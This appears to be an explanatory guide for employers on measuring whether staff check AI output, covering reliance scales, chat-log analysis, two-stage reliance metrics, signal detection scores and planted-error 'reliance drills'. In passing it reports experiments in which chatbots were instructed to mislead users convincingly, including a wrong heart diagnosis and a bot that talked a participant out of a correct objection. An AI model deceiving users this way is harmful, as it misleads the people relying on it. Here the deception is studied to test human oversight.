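Interviews with 18 students give better reason to doubt what people report about their own checking. One student counted agreement between different AI responses as a check, although models can share the same error. Another had accepted a wrong answer about tax law and concluded that judging such answers takes knowledge of the field. A third looked up the papers the AI cited because they had come across invented references before. All three might say that they verify output, but only the third described checking it against a source outside the AI. To find out whether checks catch errors, an employer has to test people on outputs with known mistakes.

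### How researchers validate a reliance scale

Many employers write their own questions and add up the answers into a score. Survey researchers first validate a scale by gathering evidence that they are interpreting the answers correctly. In *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, Hossain and Nawmi (2026) describe this process for the Generative AI Reliance Types Scale (GenAI-RTS), which they tested on 382 undergraduates at an American university.

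The researchers first defined the kinds of reliance they wanted to measure, then wrote 25 statements to match. Three academics reviewed the statements for clarity and relevance, and five were dropped as redundant or irrelevant. The remaining 20 cover planning how to use AI, critically evaluating its output, delegating limited tasks such as rephrasing, depending on it, and developing ideas in conversation with it. Students rated how far they agreed with each statement on a seven-point scale.

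Hossain and Nawmi then tested whether the statements belong together. If four statements measure the same habit, people who agree with one should tend to agree with the others. The researchers compared six ways of grouping the statements, using an index on which 1 is a perfect fit and .90 is a common minimum. Putting all the statements in one group scored only .65, while using five groups scored .92. A single "AI reliance score" would therefore have combined habits that don't go together.

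Hossain and Nawmi also checked that the statements within each group gave consistent results, and that the scale worked the same way for men and women, for students whose parents had and hadn't been to university, and for science and non-science students. Without the second check, a difference between two groups of students might only mean that they understood the statements differently. Students did not reliably distinguish "slightly disagree" from the options next to it, so the seven-point format failed its test, and Hossain and Nawmi recommend five points instead.

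Finally, they interviewed 14 students with high, middling and low scores to see whether their accounts matched the statements. They mostly did, with two exceptions. Seven students said they had depended heavily on AI in the past, but none said they still did. They may have changed, or they may have found past dependence easier to admit. Another student used AI sparingly out of fear after a disputed accusation of cheating, which could be scored as deliberate restraint.

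The most useful result for employers is that critical evaluation and dependence were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −.09. This suggests that knowing how much people say they check output doesn't help much in predicting how readily they say they accept it. Hossain and Nawmi see the result as a sign that the two are opposites, but opposites should show a strong negative correlation. The same person may check output on some tasks and accept it readily on others, much as trained employees in the Melbourne survey reported more of both. Some people also tend to agree with any statement put to them, which would hide a negative link. Either way, an employer should report the two separately and not subtract one from the other.

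Hossain and Nawmi had no records of what students did with AI, and they compared the scale only with other self-reports. A scale can pass all these validation tests and still not show whether anyone catches an error. The GenAI-RTS is also about students' essays, so an employer who adapted it would need to test it again on staff.

### Questions about one recent task

Questions about a single recent task avoid some of these problems. People remember a particular task better than their average behaviour, and they don't have to decide what "often" means. The instruction might read, "Think of the last piece of work you passed on that included AI output, even if it wasn't typical." Asking for the last one keeps people from choosing their most careful example.

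The questions below are examples and have not been validated. A sensible first step is to try them on a dozen employees and ask each person what they thought the questions meant.

| Question | What the answers can show | What they cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Before you read the output, how confident were you that the AI could do this task? (1 to 5) | Whether confident people check less | Whether their confidence was justified |
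| What did you compare the output with? (Nothing; I reread it; my own knowledge; another AI answer; a source; a calculation or test; a colleague) | Whether people verify output or only reread it | Whether the comparison would have exposed an error |
| What was your main reason for checking as much or as little as you did? | Whether people wait for something to look wrong, and whether they lack time or knowledge | How many errors never looked wrong |
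| Which parts did you pass on unchecked? | Where the gaps are, in a form that makes them easier to admit | Whether those parts were right |
| What errors did you find? | Concrete cases of error detection | Whether "none" means that the output was right or that the check failed |
| Which groups, places or points of view did the output favour or leave out? | Whether people can name a slant they noticed | Whether they had looked for one before the question prompted them, or missed others |
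| How did the output change what you already thought? | Whether people notice an influence on their own judgement | Influence they didn't notice, or whether the change was for the better |
| How many minutes did you spend checking? | Effort spent on checking, apart from effort saved on drafting | Exact times, or whether the time was well spent |

One task is weak evidence about one person, so the results are useful mainly for teams or whole workforces. If 200 randomly chosen employees answer and 60% report comparing the output with an outside source, the true share is probably between 53% and 67%, assuming they answer honestly. This is a share of employees, not of outputs, so someone who uses AI fifty times a day counts the same as someone who uses it once a week. To estimate how much unchecked output leaves the company, an employer would have to give heavy users more weight.

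The answers are also more informative when read together. An employee who spent ten minutes checking, but compared the output only with another AI answer and found no errors, may have worked conscientiously and still learned almost nothing about whether the output was right. A colleague who spent two minutes checking the original contract and corrected a date has given better evidence that her checks work, even though she would score lower on a question about effort alone.

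## What usage logs reveal about checking

Survey answers depend on what employees remember and are willing to admit, whereas chatbot logs record what each person typed, what the tool answered and when. Message counts leave out most of this detail. An employer can instead read the conversations to see, for example, whether the user asked where a figure came from or ended the chat after the first answer.

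### From messages to behaviours

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) applies this approach to conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot. It starts from a list of 24 behaviours that two professors, Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller, drew up with the company as signs of safe and effective work with AI. Only 11 are visible in a chat. The other 13 include being honest about AI's role in the work and considering the consequences of sharing it, and Anthropic thinks some of them may matter most.

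The researchers took conversations from one week in January 2026 and filtered out greetings, test messages and small talk, which left 9,830 conversations with several exchanges each. An AI model then marked each of the 11 behaviours as present or absent in every conversation, so a conversation with one request for a source counts the same as one with ten.

| What the user did | All conversations | User refined the output | User did not refine it | Claude produced a document, code or tool | Claude did not |
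|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refined the output | 85.7% | – | – | 94.1% | 84.5% |
| Clarified the goal | 51.1% | 54.5% | 30.9% | 64.0% | 49.3% |
| Gave examples of a good result | 41.1% | 44.4% | 21.8% | 52.9% | 39.5% |
| Specified a format | 30.0% | 32.4% | 16.1% | 42.8% | 28.3% |
| Identified missing context | 20.3% | 22.8% | 5.7% | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| Questioned the reasoning | 15.8% | 17.9% | 3.2% | 13.0% | 16.2% |
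| Checked facts | 8.7% | – | – | 5.5% | 9.2% |

The other four behaviours, such as setting the tone or naming the audience, appeared in 10% to 30% of conversations.

Refining means building on the first response instead of accepting it and moving on. Conversations with refining were 5.6 times as likely as those without it to include a user challenging Claude's reasoning, and 4 times as likely to include a user pointing out that Claude lacked some context. Anthropic advises users to treat the first answer as a starting point.

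Part of this link probably comes from the method. Someone who disputes an answer has already gone beyond the first response, so the model would tend to mark both behaviours at once. Longer conversations also give each behaviour more chances to appear. A user with a 5% chance of questioning the reasoning in any one message would do so at least once in 14% of three-message conversations and 40% of ten-message ones, despite being equally critical in both.

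Refining an answer is also different from verifying it, because repeated requests for a shorter or friendlier version can leave a wrong figure unchanged. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, mostly students. About 75% said they often ask for a better version of an answer, and 67% said they double-check information before acting on it. People who refined more tended to be more satisfied (a correlation of .48), but the link between verification and satisfaction was weak (.21).

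### Why users questioned finished work less

Claude produced a document, code or an interactive tool in 12.3% of conversations. In these conversations, users clarified their goal more often than in others (+14.7 percentage points) but were less likely to check facts (−3.7), question the reasoning (−3.1) or identify missing context (−5.2). The drops look small because these behaviours are rare to begin with, but fact-checking was 40% less common than in other conversations.

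These users also refined the output more often than other users. An employer who treated refinement as a sign of scrutiny would therefore give the highest ratings to the conversations with the least visible checking.

Anthropic offers three explanations. A polished result may look finished, so users stop questioning it. The tasks may differ, since factual precision matters less in a screen design than in a legal analysis. Or users may evaluate the work elsewhere, by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague.

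The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI Fluency Index* adopts the first explanation, stating that users check output less often the more polished it looks. But Anthropic compared conversations that produced a document, code or tool with conversations that didn't. These differ in many ways besides polish, which Anthropic didn't measure. The high rate of refinement fits the third explanation at least as well. Someone who runs a program, sees it crash and asks for a fix has evaluated it, though the chat may contain only the request.

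An employer could learn more about how users check AI output by comparing similar tasks with and without a finished document, and by looking at code separately from memos, since people can run code. Asking a sample of users what they did after leaving the chat would help more than either comparison.

The sample mixes work with private use and probably overrepresents early adopters, so its percentages are not a standard for a workforce. The results were stable across days and six languages, which is reassuring about the sample but doesn't show that the labels are accurate. Anthropic reports no accuracy figures for the model's judgements, and even a good classifier can give misleading counts when a behaviour is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 conversations contain a fact-check, and the model finds 40 of them but wrongly flags 4% of the other 950. It would report 78 fact-checks, about half of them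 false. An employer who tries this should first have people label a few hundred conversations by hand and compare their labels with the model's.

### Where the checking takes place

Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work* (September 2026) describes interviews in which an AI asked 129 people who had signed up for the company's AI courses about recent work they had done with Claude. About half (51%) said they had compared its output with something outside the conversation, such as a source document, their own data, another person or another AI. People mostly checked code by testing it, research by looking up sources, and writing by relying on their own knowledge or a colleague's careful read.

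That 51% is a share of enthusiasts, so it can't be compared with the 8.7% of conversations that contained a fact-check. Still, most of the checks people described would leave little or no trace in a chat log. The index is best read as a record of visible checking, so its low figures are weak evidence that users don't check.

Sixty-two participants named something that made Claude's work hard to judge, most often a lack of expertise in the subject. Anthropic had expected time pressure to be the most common reason. Some people without a technical background had let Claude lead them through software projects even though they couldn't tell good code from bad. One learner watched gardening videos to learn enough to judge Claude's recommendations.

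Eighteen people also described an error that got past them, and half of them said it had changed how they work. Some now make Claude quote its source before it recommends anything. Others approve each step of a long task instead of reviewing only at the end. An employer would see these new habits in a log, but that would not prove that the habits catch more errors.

Anthropic sells Claude, and its article recommends Claude features for checking Claude's work. The participants were unpaid volunteers, mostly daily users, describing their own behaviour. The interviews are useful for listing where checking happens, but not for estimating how common it is.

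Nor is questioning the chatbot an independent check, although some people in *The Decision to Verify* (2026) used it as one.

For *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) logged the clicks, typing and pasting of 77 people using a chatbot set up to give some false answers. On one task, a group who relied heavily on those answers had first paused and then asked follow-up questions. One participant explained to the chatbot why they disagreed, "and it convinced me". The researchers had told the chatbot to stand by its errors, so follow-up questions may work better with an ordinary chatbot. But someone labelling the log by behaviour would still record that this participant questioned the chatbot's reasoning.

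### Five other traces an employer could use

Many workplace tools also record what people do with an output. Each of these records has at least two plausible interpretations, as the invented numbers below illustrate.

| Trace | Number in the log | Innocent reading | Worrying reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | He accepts 95% of suggestions | He uses the tool only where it works well | He accepts out of habit |
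| Time before acceptance | She accepts after two seconds | It was the line she was about to type | She didn't read it |
| Amount of editing | She changes 2% of the text | She checked the draft and it was right | She pasted it in unread |
| Sources opened | He opens one cited source in twenty | He checks against the original files instead | He takes a citation as proof |
| Later corrections | The team corrects 12 errors in a month | Colleagues look for errors and record them | Errors keep getting past the first check |

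*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions tended to involve developers and projects with higher past acceptance rates. This could mean that some people accept suggestions without much thought, or that the tool suits some projects better than others.

With agents, the equivalent of acceptance is letting the program run without approving each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code did this in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps against 5% for new users, which suggests that they had not simply become complacent. Anthropic interprets this as users no longer approving every step but intervening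 when something goes wrong. This is plausible, although not every interruption reflects oversight. About a third supplied missing context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

People often revisit an AI output after accepting it. In *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) tracked what 1,141 developers did with code suggestions they had accepted. The developers abandoned 31% of these suggestions within 15 minutes, so an acceptance rate alone would greatly overstate how much AI code they relied on. They mostly either kept a suggestion nearly whole or deleted it. The suggestions came from models of 2024 and early 2025, and code from newer models may need less repair.

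The kind of edit matters as well as the amount. In that study, 56% of edits changed what the code did and 14% improved its quality, such as by fixing a syntax error. A change in what the code does may be a correction or a new idea. In an office document, someone can rewrite half the sentences without correcting the one wrong date.

Timing is better evidence that an employee didn't check an answer carefully than that she did. If she reads 250 words a minute and sends off a 500-word answer after ten seconds, she hasn't read it all. If she waits ten minutes, she may have checked every line or been doing something else. Very short times can also reveal underreliance. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) found in a pilot that developers who rejected a suggestion within 0.3 seconds had consistently not considered it.

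People seldom open the sources a chatbot cites. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. ChatGPT had the highest click rate, about 12%, yet satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5. The study is small, and some students may have known the answers. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) warns that citations often fail to support the claims they accompany, so a reader who opens a source still has to find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim.

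Of the five traces, only later corrections directly involve a known error. They are more informative if the record includes who found the error and whether the work had already left the team. Without those details, ten mistakes that the author fixes before sending a report would be counted the same as ten that clients complain about, even though they call for opposite responses.

Combining traces helps, but only to a limited extent. In Liu and colleagues' trip-planning task, people who relied heavily on the false answers copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who relied on them little did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited what they had pasted. But of the 54 behaviour patterns that held up in further data, only 18 had a clear link to high or low overreliance, and the researchers say they have too little data to build a model that predicts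 it. An employer could reasonably use a suspicious combination of traces to choose which work to review, but would need outputs with known answers to decide who is careless.

### Privacy and the effect of being watched

Reading conversations to study workers' behaviour is far more intrusive than counting conversations, and employers often already have the means to do it. Microsoft keeps workers' Copilot prompts and answers in a hidden mailbox folder that compliance staff can search, according to vendor documentation cited in *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* (Illingworth, 2026). Illingworth knows of no proven case in which an employer disciplined someone for what they typed into such a tool.

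The logs also include personal use. Harmonic Security, a security company, analysed nearly two million minutes of AI sessions and found that 45.6% of personal AI activity ran on employer-paid plans (reported in Salivio, 2026, *Employees use personal AI accounts for work, study*). A manager searching the logs for unchecked figures could therefore come across a health question or a job application.

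Employers can avoid much of this exposure. Anthropic's researchers worked with anonymised conversations and published only overall rates. An employer could likewise label conversations automatically, delete the text soon afterwards, and report results only for groups large enough that nobody can identify a colleague.

How staff respond to monitoring also depends on how their employer does it. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, Ravid, White and colleagues found more positive attitudes where organisations monitored openly and less invasively. They also found that monitoring without an explicit purpose did not improve performance. Some respondents in *Accountability Capture* (2025), a study of record-keeping about AI systems, described employees who became "less active with their work" or depressed because of an "Orwellian feeling".

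Monitoring can also make usage logs misleading. In the experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, workers who knew that an evaluator would see their reliance on AI spent about 10% longer on their first answers, which would have made them look more careful than the others in a log. But they got no more of those answers right, and they were no better at choosing which recommendations to follow.

Their fear of being judged had some basis. When returning workers later rated one another, they penalised a partner slightly more for accepting three extra recommendations than for getting one answer wrong, even though their pay depended only on the partner's accuracy.

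Employees who don't want to be watched can use another tool, and many already do. TechCentral.ie's *Risky shadow AI use remains widespread* (2026) reports that 47% of people using generative AI at work did so through personal accounts that their companies don't oversee. In an early 2026 Gartner survey described by Dynamic Business, 88% of employees with access to a company AI tool also used personal ones for work.

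These findings don't show that monitoring drove employees to unapproved tools. The employees in Gartner's survey wanted to save time. Microsoft's reasons for unapproved use in the UK include familiarity with the tools from private life, cited by 41% of employees, and the lack of a company-approved option, cited by 28%. Monitoring may be another reason, but an employer that wants complete logs probably has to start by providing a tool employees like.

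The riskiest use of AI can happen outside the approved tools, where an approved chatbot's logs would not record it. In autumn 2025, staff at the Dutch municipality of Eindhoven uploaded residents' personal data, including youth-care documents, to public AI websites. *Is It Safe to Use ChatGPT for Work?* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the council discovered this by checking a sample of its outgoing internet traffic.

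Employees' moves to personal accounts can make a workforce look more careful. Imagine that 100 employees use the company chatbot and 50 of them visibly check its answers. The company announces that it will monitor conversations, and 20 of those who don't check switch to personal accounts. The logs now show 50 of 80 users checking, so the rate has risen from 50% to 63% although nobody has changed their checking habits. Before concluding that monitoring made employees more careful, the employer should see whether the number of people in the logs has fallen.

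## Testing whether employees catch errors

An employer can test whether staff notice wrong output by giving them tasks with known answers, or by putting mistakes into AI output and seeing who catches them. This takes more work than a questionnaire, but it measures what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's own ratings of their reliance on an AI system explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice. Such tests are still uncommon. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found 16 scales of AI literacy, only three of which test performance.

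### Answering before and after seeing the AI's answer

In a two-stage test, a person answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then answers again. The first answer shows what the person would have done without help. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used this procedure with 200 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake and received a small payment for every correct decision. The AI was normally right 86% of the time and would have given only two or three wrong answers in 16 reviews, so the researchers chose reviews on which it was wrong half the time.

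Suppose two employees, A and B, each make 100 decisions in this way. They keep their first answer whenever the AI agrees with it.

| First answers | Decisions | A switches to the AI's answer | B switches to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 40 | – | – |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 10 | – | – |
| Only the AI right | 30 | 24 | 30 |
| Only the employee right | 20 | 12 | 6 |

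Working alone, each employee would be right 60% of the time and the AI 70%. The usual measures come from these counts.

| Measure | Calculation | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the AI's ÷ all decisions | 86% | 86% |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 72% | 72% |
| Accuracy | Right final answers ÷ all decisions | 72% | 84% |
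| Accuracy after disagreement | Right final answers ÷ initial disagreements, counting only those cases | 64% | 88% |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Correct switches ÷ cases where the person was wrong and the AI right | .80 | 1.0 |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Correct refusals ÷ cases where the person was right and the AI wrong | .40 | .70 |

The first two measures are the same for A and B, because both accept the AI's answer in 36 of the 50 disagreements. But B accepts it mostly when it is right. Someone who switched to the AI's answer in a random 72% of disagreements would be right about 67% of the time overall. A's judgement adds only five percentage points to that, while B's adds 17. The best possible score is 90%, because neither the employee nor the AI has the right answer in ten cases.

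A manager might be pleased with A, whose 72% beats both her own 60% and the AI's 70%. Schemmer and colleagues would call this appropriate reliance, a term they reserve for cases where a person and an AI together outperform either one alone. Yet A followed the AI in 60% of the cases where it contradicted her right answer. That may be acceptable for sorting customer feedback, but not for approving payments, where 12 right decisions turned into wrong ones could cost far more than the 24 corrections saved.

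RAIR and RSR need to be read together. In the hotel experiment, people who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation had an RSR of .72 but a RAIR of only .30. They mostly kept their own answers, whether right or wrong, so a measure of overreliance alone would have made them look careful. An overall score can also hide how people respond to wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (38%) as without them (40%).

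A low RSR doesn't necessarily mean that someone was careless. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, from random ones. If nothing distinguished the AI's wrong answers in the example from its right ones, A would do best to accept every answer. She would be right 70% of the time, with a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0. Before using such a test, an employer should ask someone who knows the subject whether it's possible to spot the wrong answers.

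### Why one person can have several overreliance rates

Researchers calculate the overreliance rate in different ways. The simplest is to divide the number of wrong AI answers a person accepts by the number they see. For A, that is 22 out of 30, or 73%. But this includes the ten cases in which A had already made the same mistake, so the AI did not mislead her. Leaving those cases out gives 12 out of 20, or 60%, which is the same as 1 minus her RSR.

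Raees and Papangelis list a third formula, which divides the number of right answers that a person changed to wrong ones by the number of initial disagreements. A's rate on this measure is 24%. B's rates on the three measures are 53%, 30% and 12%. B is the better judge by all three, but one study could report 24% and another 73% for the same behaviour.

Another problem with the third formula is that the rate falls when the AI improves, even if the person doesn't. Suppose a new model were right in 40 of the 50 disagreements instead of 30. If A still followed 60% of the advice that contradicted her right answers, her rate would halve from 24% to 12%. RSR would stay at .40, so it is better for comparing results before and after a software update.

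Two of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review instead use odds to measure how strongly the AI sways people. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) gives the formula for this measure, called automation bias. It is the odds that a person switches from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, divided by the odds that they correctly refuse to switch. In 100 decisions, A switches 12 times and correctly refuses 8 times, so her ratio is (12 ÷ 88) ÷ (8 ÷ 92), or about 1.6. B's is about 0.4. A value above 1 means that the person switches to the AI's wrong answer more often than they refuse it. RSR uses the same cases and is easier to explain to a manager, so it is probably the better figure to report.

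The two-stage procedure may make people look more careful than they are. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) lists answering before seeing the AI's advice among three techniques that earlier researchers used to reduce overreliance. At work, people usually see the AI's answer first and may never form their own. An employer could check for this by giving a random half of the staff the same questions with the AI's answer shown from the start, then comparing how often each half ends up with the AI's wrong answers.

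### Poor judgement or a habit of saying yes

An employee may miss errors because she can't tell them from correct output, or because she accepts nearly everything. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements made under uncertainty, separates these two causes. In this theory, sensitivity is how well someone tells right output from wrong, and bias is a general tendency to accept or reject output.

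Suppose three employees each check an AI-written report with 50 statements, of which 10 are wrong.

| Employee | Errors caught | Right statements changed | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 9 of 10 | 4 of 40 | 2.56 | 0 |
| D | 9 of 10 | 20 of 40 | 1.28 | −0.64 (leans towards rejecting) |
| E | 5 of 10 | 4 of 40 | 1.28 | +0.64 (leans towards accepting) |

The formulas are:

sensitivity = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of right statements changed)

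bias = −½ × [z(share of errors caught) + z(share of right statements changed)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. A sensitivity of 0 means the person rejects right and wrong statements equally often.

A test that counted only the errors caught would rank D equal to C, although D also wrongly changed half of the correct statements. It would also rank E well below D, although they distinguish correct statements from errors equally well. If E's manager just told her to be more suspicious, she might end up like D, catching four more errors but changing 16 more correct statements. To become more like C, she would need to know more about the subject or use better sources.

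For this reason, Peh and colleagues include true but surprising statements alongside the errors in their test, and people must catch the errors and leave the correct content alone. They also adjust for small numbers. The formula would give someone who caught all ten errors an infinite sensitivity, so they add 0.5 to the number of errors caught and 1 to the total, which turns 10 out of 10 into 10.5 out of 11. They make the same adjustment when counting the correct statements that people changed.

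How suspicious an employee should be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If passing on an error does 19 times as much harm as changing a correct statement, it is best to reject any statement with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. If both do equal harm, the threshold is 50%. Overreliance then means accepting AI output too readily, given the harm each mistake would do.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the same theory to decisions like A's and B's, but reverses the sign of the bias score. It counts following correct advice as a hit, so a negative bias means a tendency to accept advice. Comparing bias scores from different tests therefore requires knowing what each test counts as a hit. By the paper's method, A's sensitivity is about 0.6 and B's is about 2.6.

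### Planting errors in AI output

Employees who know they are being tested may check more carefully than usual. An announced test therefore measures which errors they can catch, while an unannounced one comes closer to measuring which errors they do catch in ordinary work. Hunter and colleagues propose unannounced tests that they call reliance drills. An organisation secretly puts a mistake into the output of an AI tool that its staff already use, then watches whether the user rejects it. One of their examples is a clinic where doctors use AI to draft replies to patients' emails.

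The investigator needs a mistake that isn't obvious but would matter if it got through. For the clinic, this means a small piece of wrong medical information that could harm a patient. Where speed also matters, the error has to be serious enough to outweigh the time saved. If nobody can say how serious that is, Hunter and colleagues suggest using errors of varying severity. The evidence of overreliance is weak if an employee misses a subtle error and much stronger if they miss a glaring one.

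They also suggest telling the AI to make the mistake itself. In a demonstration, they told GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to mislead the user convincingly, and it gave the wrong heart condition for a sound heard through a stethoscope. This may no longer work well. Peh and colleagues told a current commercial model five times to state a falsehood about the test materials. It refused each time and sometimes explained why, which would have revealed the error. They now use a program to insert errors after the model has replied.

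An employer can do the same by hand. An expert takes a real AI answer, checks that it is correct, introduces one error and records the original wording. The invented examples below are for a summary of a supplier contract.

| Edit | Example | How an employee could respond correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Change a detail | The notice period becomes 30 days instead of 60 | Compare the figure with the contract |
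| Add an unsupported claim | The summary mentions a discount that isn't in the contract | Look for the discount and find nothing |
| Leave something out | The summary omits a penalty for late payment | Read the contract for missing points |
| Keep a surprising truth | The supplier really can raise prices without notice | Confirm it and leave it alone |

Machine-written summaries often add unsupported claims or leave information out, according to studies that Peh and colleagues cite. The last row contains no error and is meant to catch employees who are too suspicious. The employee should have every document needed to find the mistake, but the documents should not hint at where it is.

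A drill during ordinary work gives the most realistic result, but the planted mistake could reach a patient or client. Hunter and colleagues advise more caution where people work under time pressure, make irreversible decisions or have few safeguards. A manager could secretly time drills to avoid emergencies, and some staff could have the right to suspend a drill. Where an error could be catastrophic, as in the control of nuclear weapons, Hunter and colleagues would allow drills only in a separate training environment.

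**Running the drill.** In the clinic example, about one draft in a thousand contains a planted error. The email system blocks the doctor from sending anything during the drill, so trying to send the faulty draft counts as a failure but does no harm.

The investigator then checks whether the false information spread any further and corrects it if it did. The investigator should also tell the employee exactly what was false, even if they passed, because they may otherwise remember it as fact.

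**Debriefing staff.** Hunter and colleagues worry that drills could make employees anxious, drive them to AI tools the organisation doesn't monitor, or make them reject good advice. A debriefing explains the purpose of the drill and reminds people that the tool is also often right. There is some experimental support for the last worry. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people made diagrams using an AI with errors put into 10%, 30% or 50% of its output. People who saw more errors used the AI less. These rates are far higher than one in a thousand, but an employer who ran many drills in a single week could still make the tool seem worse to staff than it is. Telling them which errors were planted should help.

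Hunter and colleagues recommend giving an employee who misses an error a simple warning first, and adding training only if the problem continues. If many employees miss errors, the problem may be how the organisation uses the tool, and managers may need to add safeguards or stop using it for that task.

### What drills can miss and how to test them

The proposed drill has two weaknesses as a measure. First, a person passes by reporting every planted mistake, so someone who rejected every draft would get a perfect score. An employer can fix this by also recording what the same people do with a sample of correct drafts. Second, the drill doesn't test whether the person would have done better alone, which Hunter and colleagues' own definition of overreliance requires. A junior doctor who misses a wrong dose may not have known the right one, in which case she may need medical training more than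 a warning about AI. Giving the same question to similar staff without AI would show how many of them could have answered it.

Nobody seems to have published a workplace trial of reliance drills since the proposal appeared in 2024. Hunter and colleagues outline a trial that would be a reasonable start. At least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult multiple-choice questions in an hour. One group would work alone, another would have AI assistance, and a third would have the same assistance but face one or two planted errors and then hear how they did. If drills work, the AI should mislead the third group less often than the second on the remaining questions. If the third group also scored lower overall, the drills would have made people too suspicious. An optional fourth group, which would see the planted errors but get no feedback, seems worth including because without it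 the researchers couldn't tell whether the feedback made the difference.

The nearest existing practice is the simulated phishing exercise, in which a company sends its own staff fake scam emails to see who falls for them. Hunter and colleagues use it as a model for drills that a company could run itself or buy from specialists. They don't report whether such exercises make staff better at resisting real scams, so the comparison is evidence that drills are practical, but not that they reduce overreliance. The tasks also differ, because an employee can safely ignore a suspicious email from a stranger but has to reject an AI tool's errors while still accepting most of its work.

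*How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) offers a precedent for planting errors in a live chatbot, though with school students instead of employees. The students designed their own chatbots, and the software secretly rewrote some replies to be fluent but wrong. It did this only when it had rated a student's instructions to the chatbot as poor, so students who wrote better instructions saw fewer errors. That suits a lesson about writing instructions, but an employer comparing staff would have to assign the errors at random.

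### How little five errors show about one person

Suppose an employee catches 70% of errors in the long run. The chance that she catches all five planted errors is .7 × .7 × .7 × .7 × .7, or 17%. The table shows how people with different catch rates would do under two possible pass marks, if each error is an independent and equally difficult test.

| Errors caught in the long run | Chance of catching all five | Chance of catching at least four |
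|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 19% |
| 70% | 17% | 53% |
| 90% | 59% | 92% |

Requiring a perfect score would fail 41% of the people who catch 90% of errors, but allowing one miss would pass more than half of those who catch only 70%. A test with so few errors has no pass mark that avoids both problems.

Even a perfect score on a short test proves little. Peh and colleagues calculate how many times they must run an AI model to be confident that it rarely does something, and the same arithmetic applies to people. At the usual 95% confidence level, someone who catches five errors out of five could still have a true catch rate as low as 55%. After ten out of ten, the lower limit is 74%. Showing that a person catches at least 90% of errors would take 29 catches in a row.

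Drills as rare as those in the clinic example would take too long to produce that many. A doctor who sends 30 AI-drafted emails a day, 220 days a year, would see about seven planted errors a year and need more than four years to reach 29. By then, the clinic would probably have replaced the tool several times. More frequent drills would produce a result sooner, but they would also disrupt more work and make staff expect them.

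Results for a group are much more useful. If 60 employees face five planted errors each and catch 210 of the 300, the group's catch rate is probably between about 65% and 75%. The true range is somewhat wider because one person's results are not fully independent of each other. A group result could show that one department needs help or that a new checklist has worked. For one employee who catches four out of five errors, the range is 28% to 99%, which could hardly justify a decision about that person's career.

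The errors also need to come from varied tasks. Peh and colleagues note that a person's performance on one task only weakly predicts their performance on another. An accountant may notice a wrong total but miss a wrong legal term, so five errors of the same kind would measure one skill five times. When Peh and colleagues tried their grading rules on simulated candidates, one careless slip was enough to fail the test if each skill had only one task. With two shorter tasks per skill, one slip no longer decided the result, though a leak of private information still did, because they think good work elsewhere should not make up for it.

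A test can also measure the AI's ability instead of the employee's. When Peh and colleagues gave a model a faulty draft and its source, the model corrected every error in all 15 runs. An employee could therefore pass by pasting both into a chatbot. That might be a good way to check a summary at work, but it would show little about whether she could find the errors herself or would think to look for them without being told to.

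Peh and colleagues use the term "AI floor" for the chance that someone without the skill passes a task by using the AI in such an undemanding way. If the floor is c, an employer needs (1 + c) ÷ (1 − c) times as many tasks for the same precision, at least for people whose ability roughly matches the task's difficulty. A floor of 50% triples the number of tasks needed. Peh and colleagues work for an institute that is developing a commercial test, and their evidence so far comes from simulations. The arithmetic doesn't depend on either fact, but it isn't yet known whether their test predicts how people check AI output at work.

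### Work without a single right answer

An AI-written strategy memo contains dozens of choices about facts, emphasis and argument, so an employee has no single piece of advice to accept or refuse. They may keep the structure, reject a recommendation and rewrite the opening. The agreement fraction, RAIR and RSR therefore have no clear meaning here.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests measuring how much of the output a person adopts, for instance by counting words. This measure, like the amount of editing in a usage log, can't show whether the reliance was appropriate. The paper also suggests checking whether people achieve their goals, possibly days or weeks later. For a memo, this could mean asking whether the project it recommended went well, although many other things will have affected the result by then.

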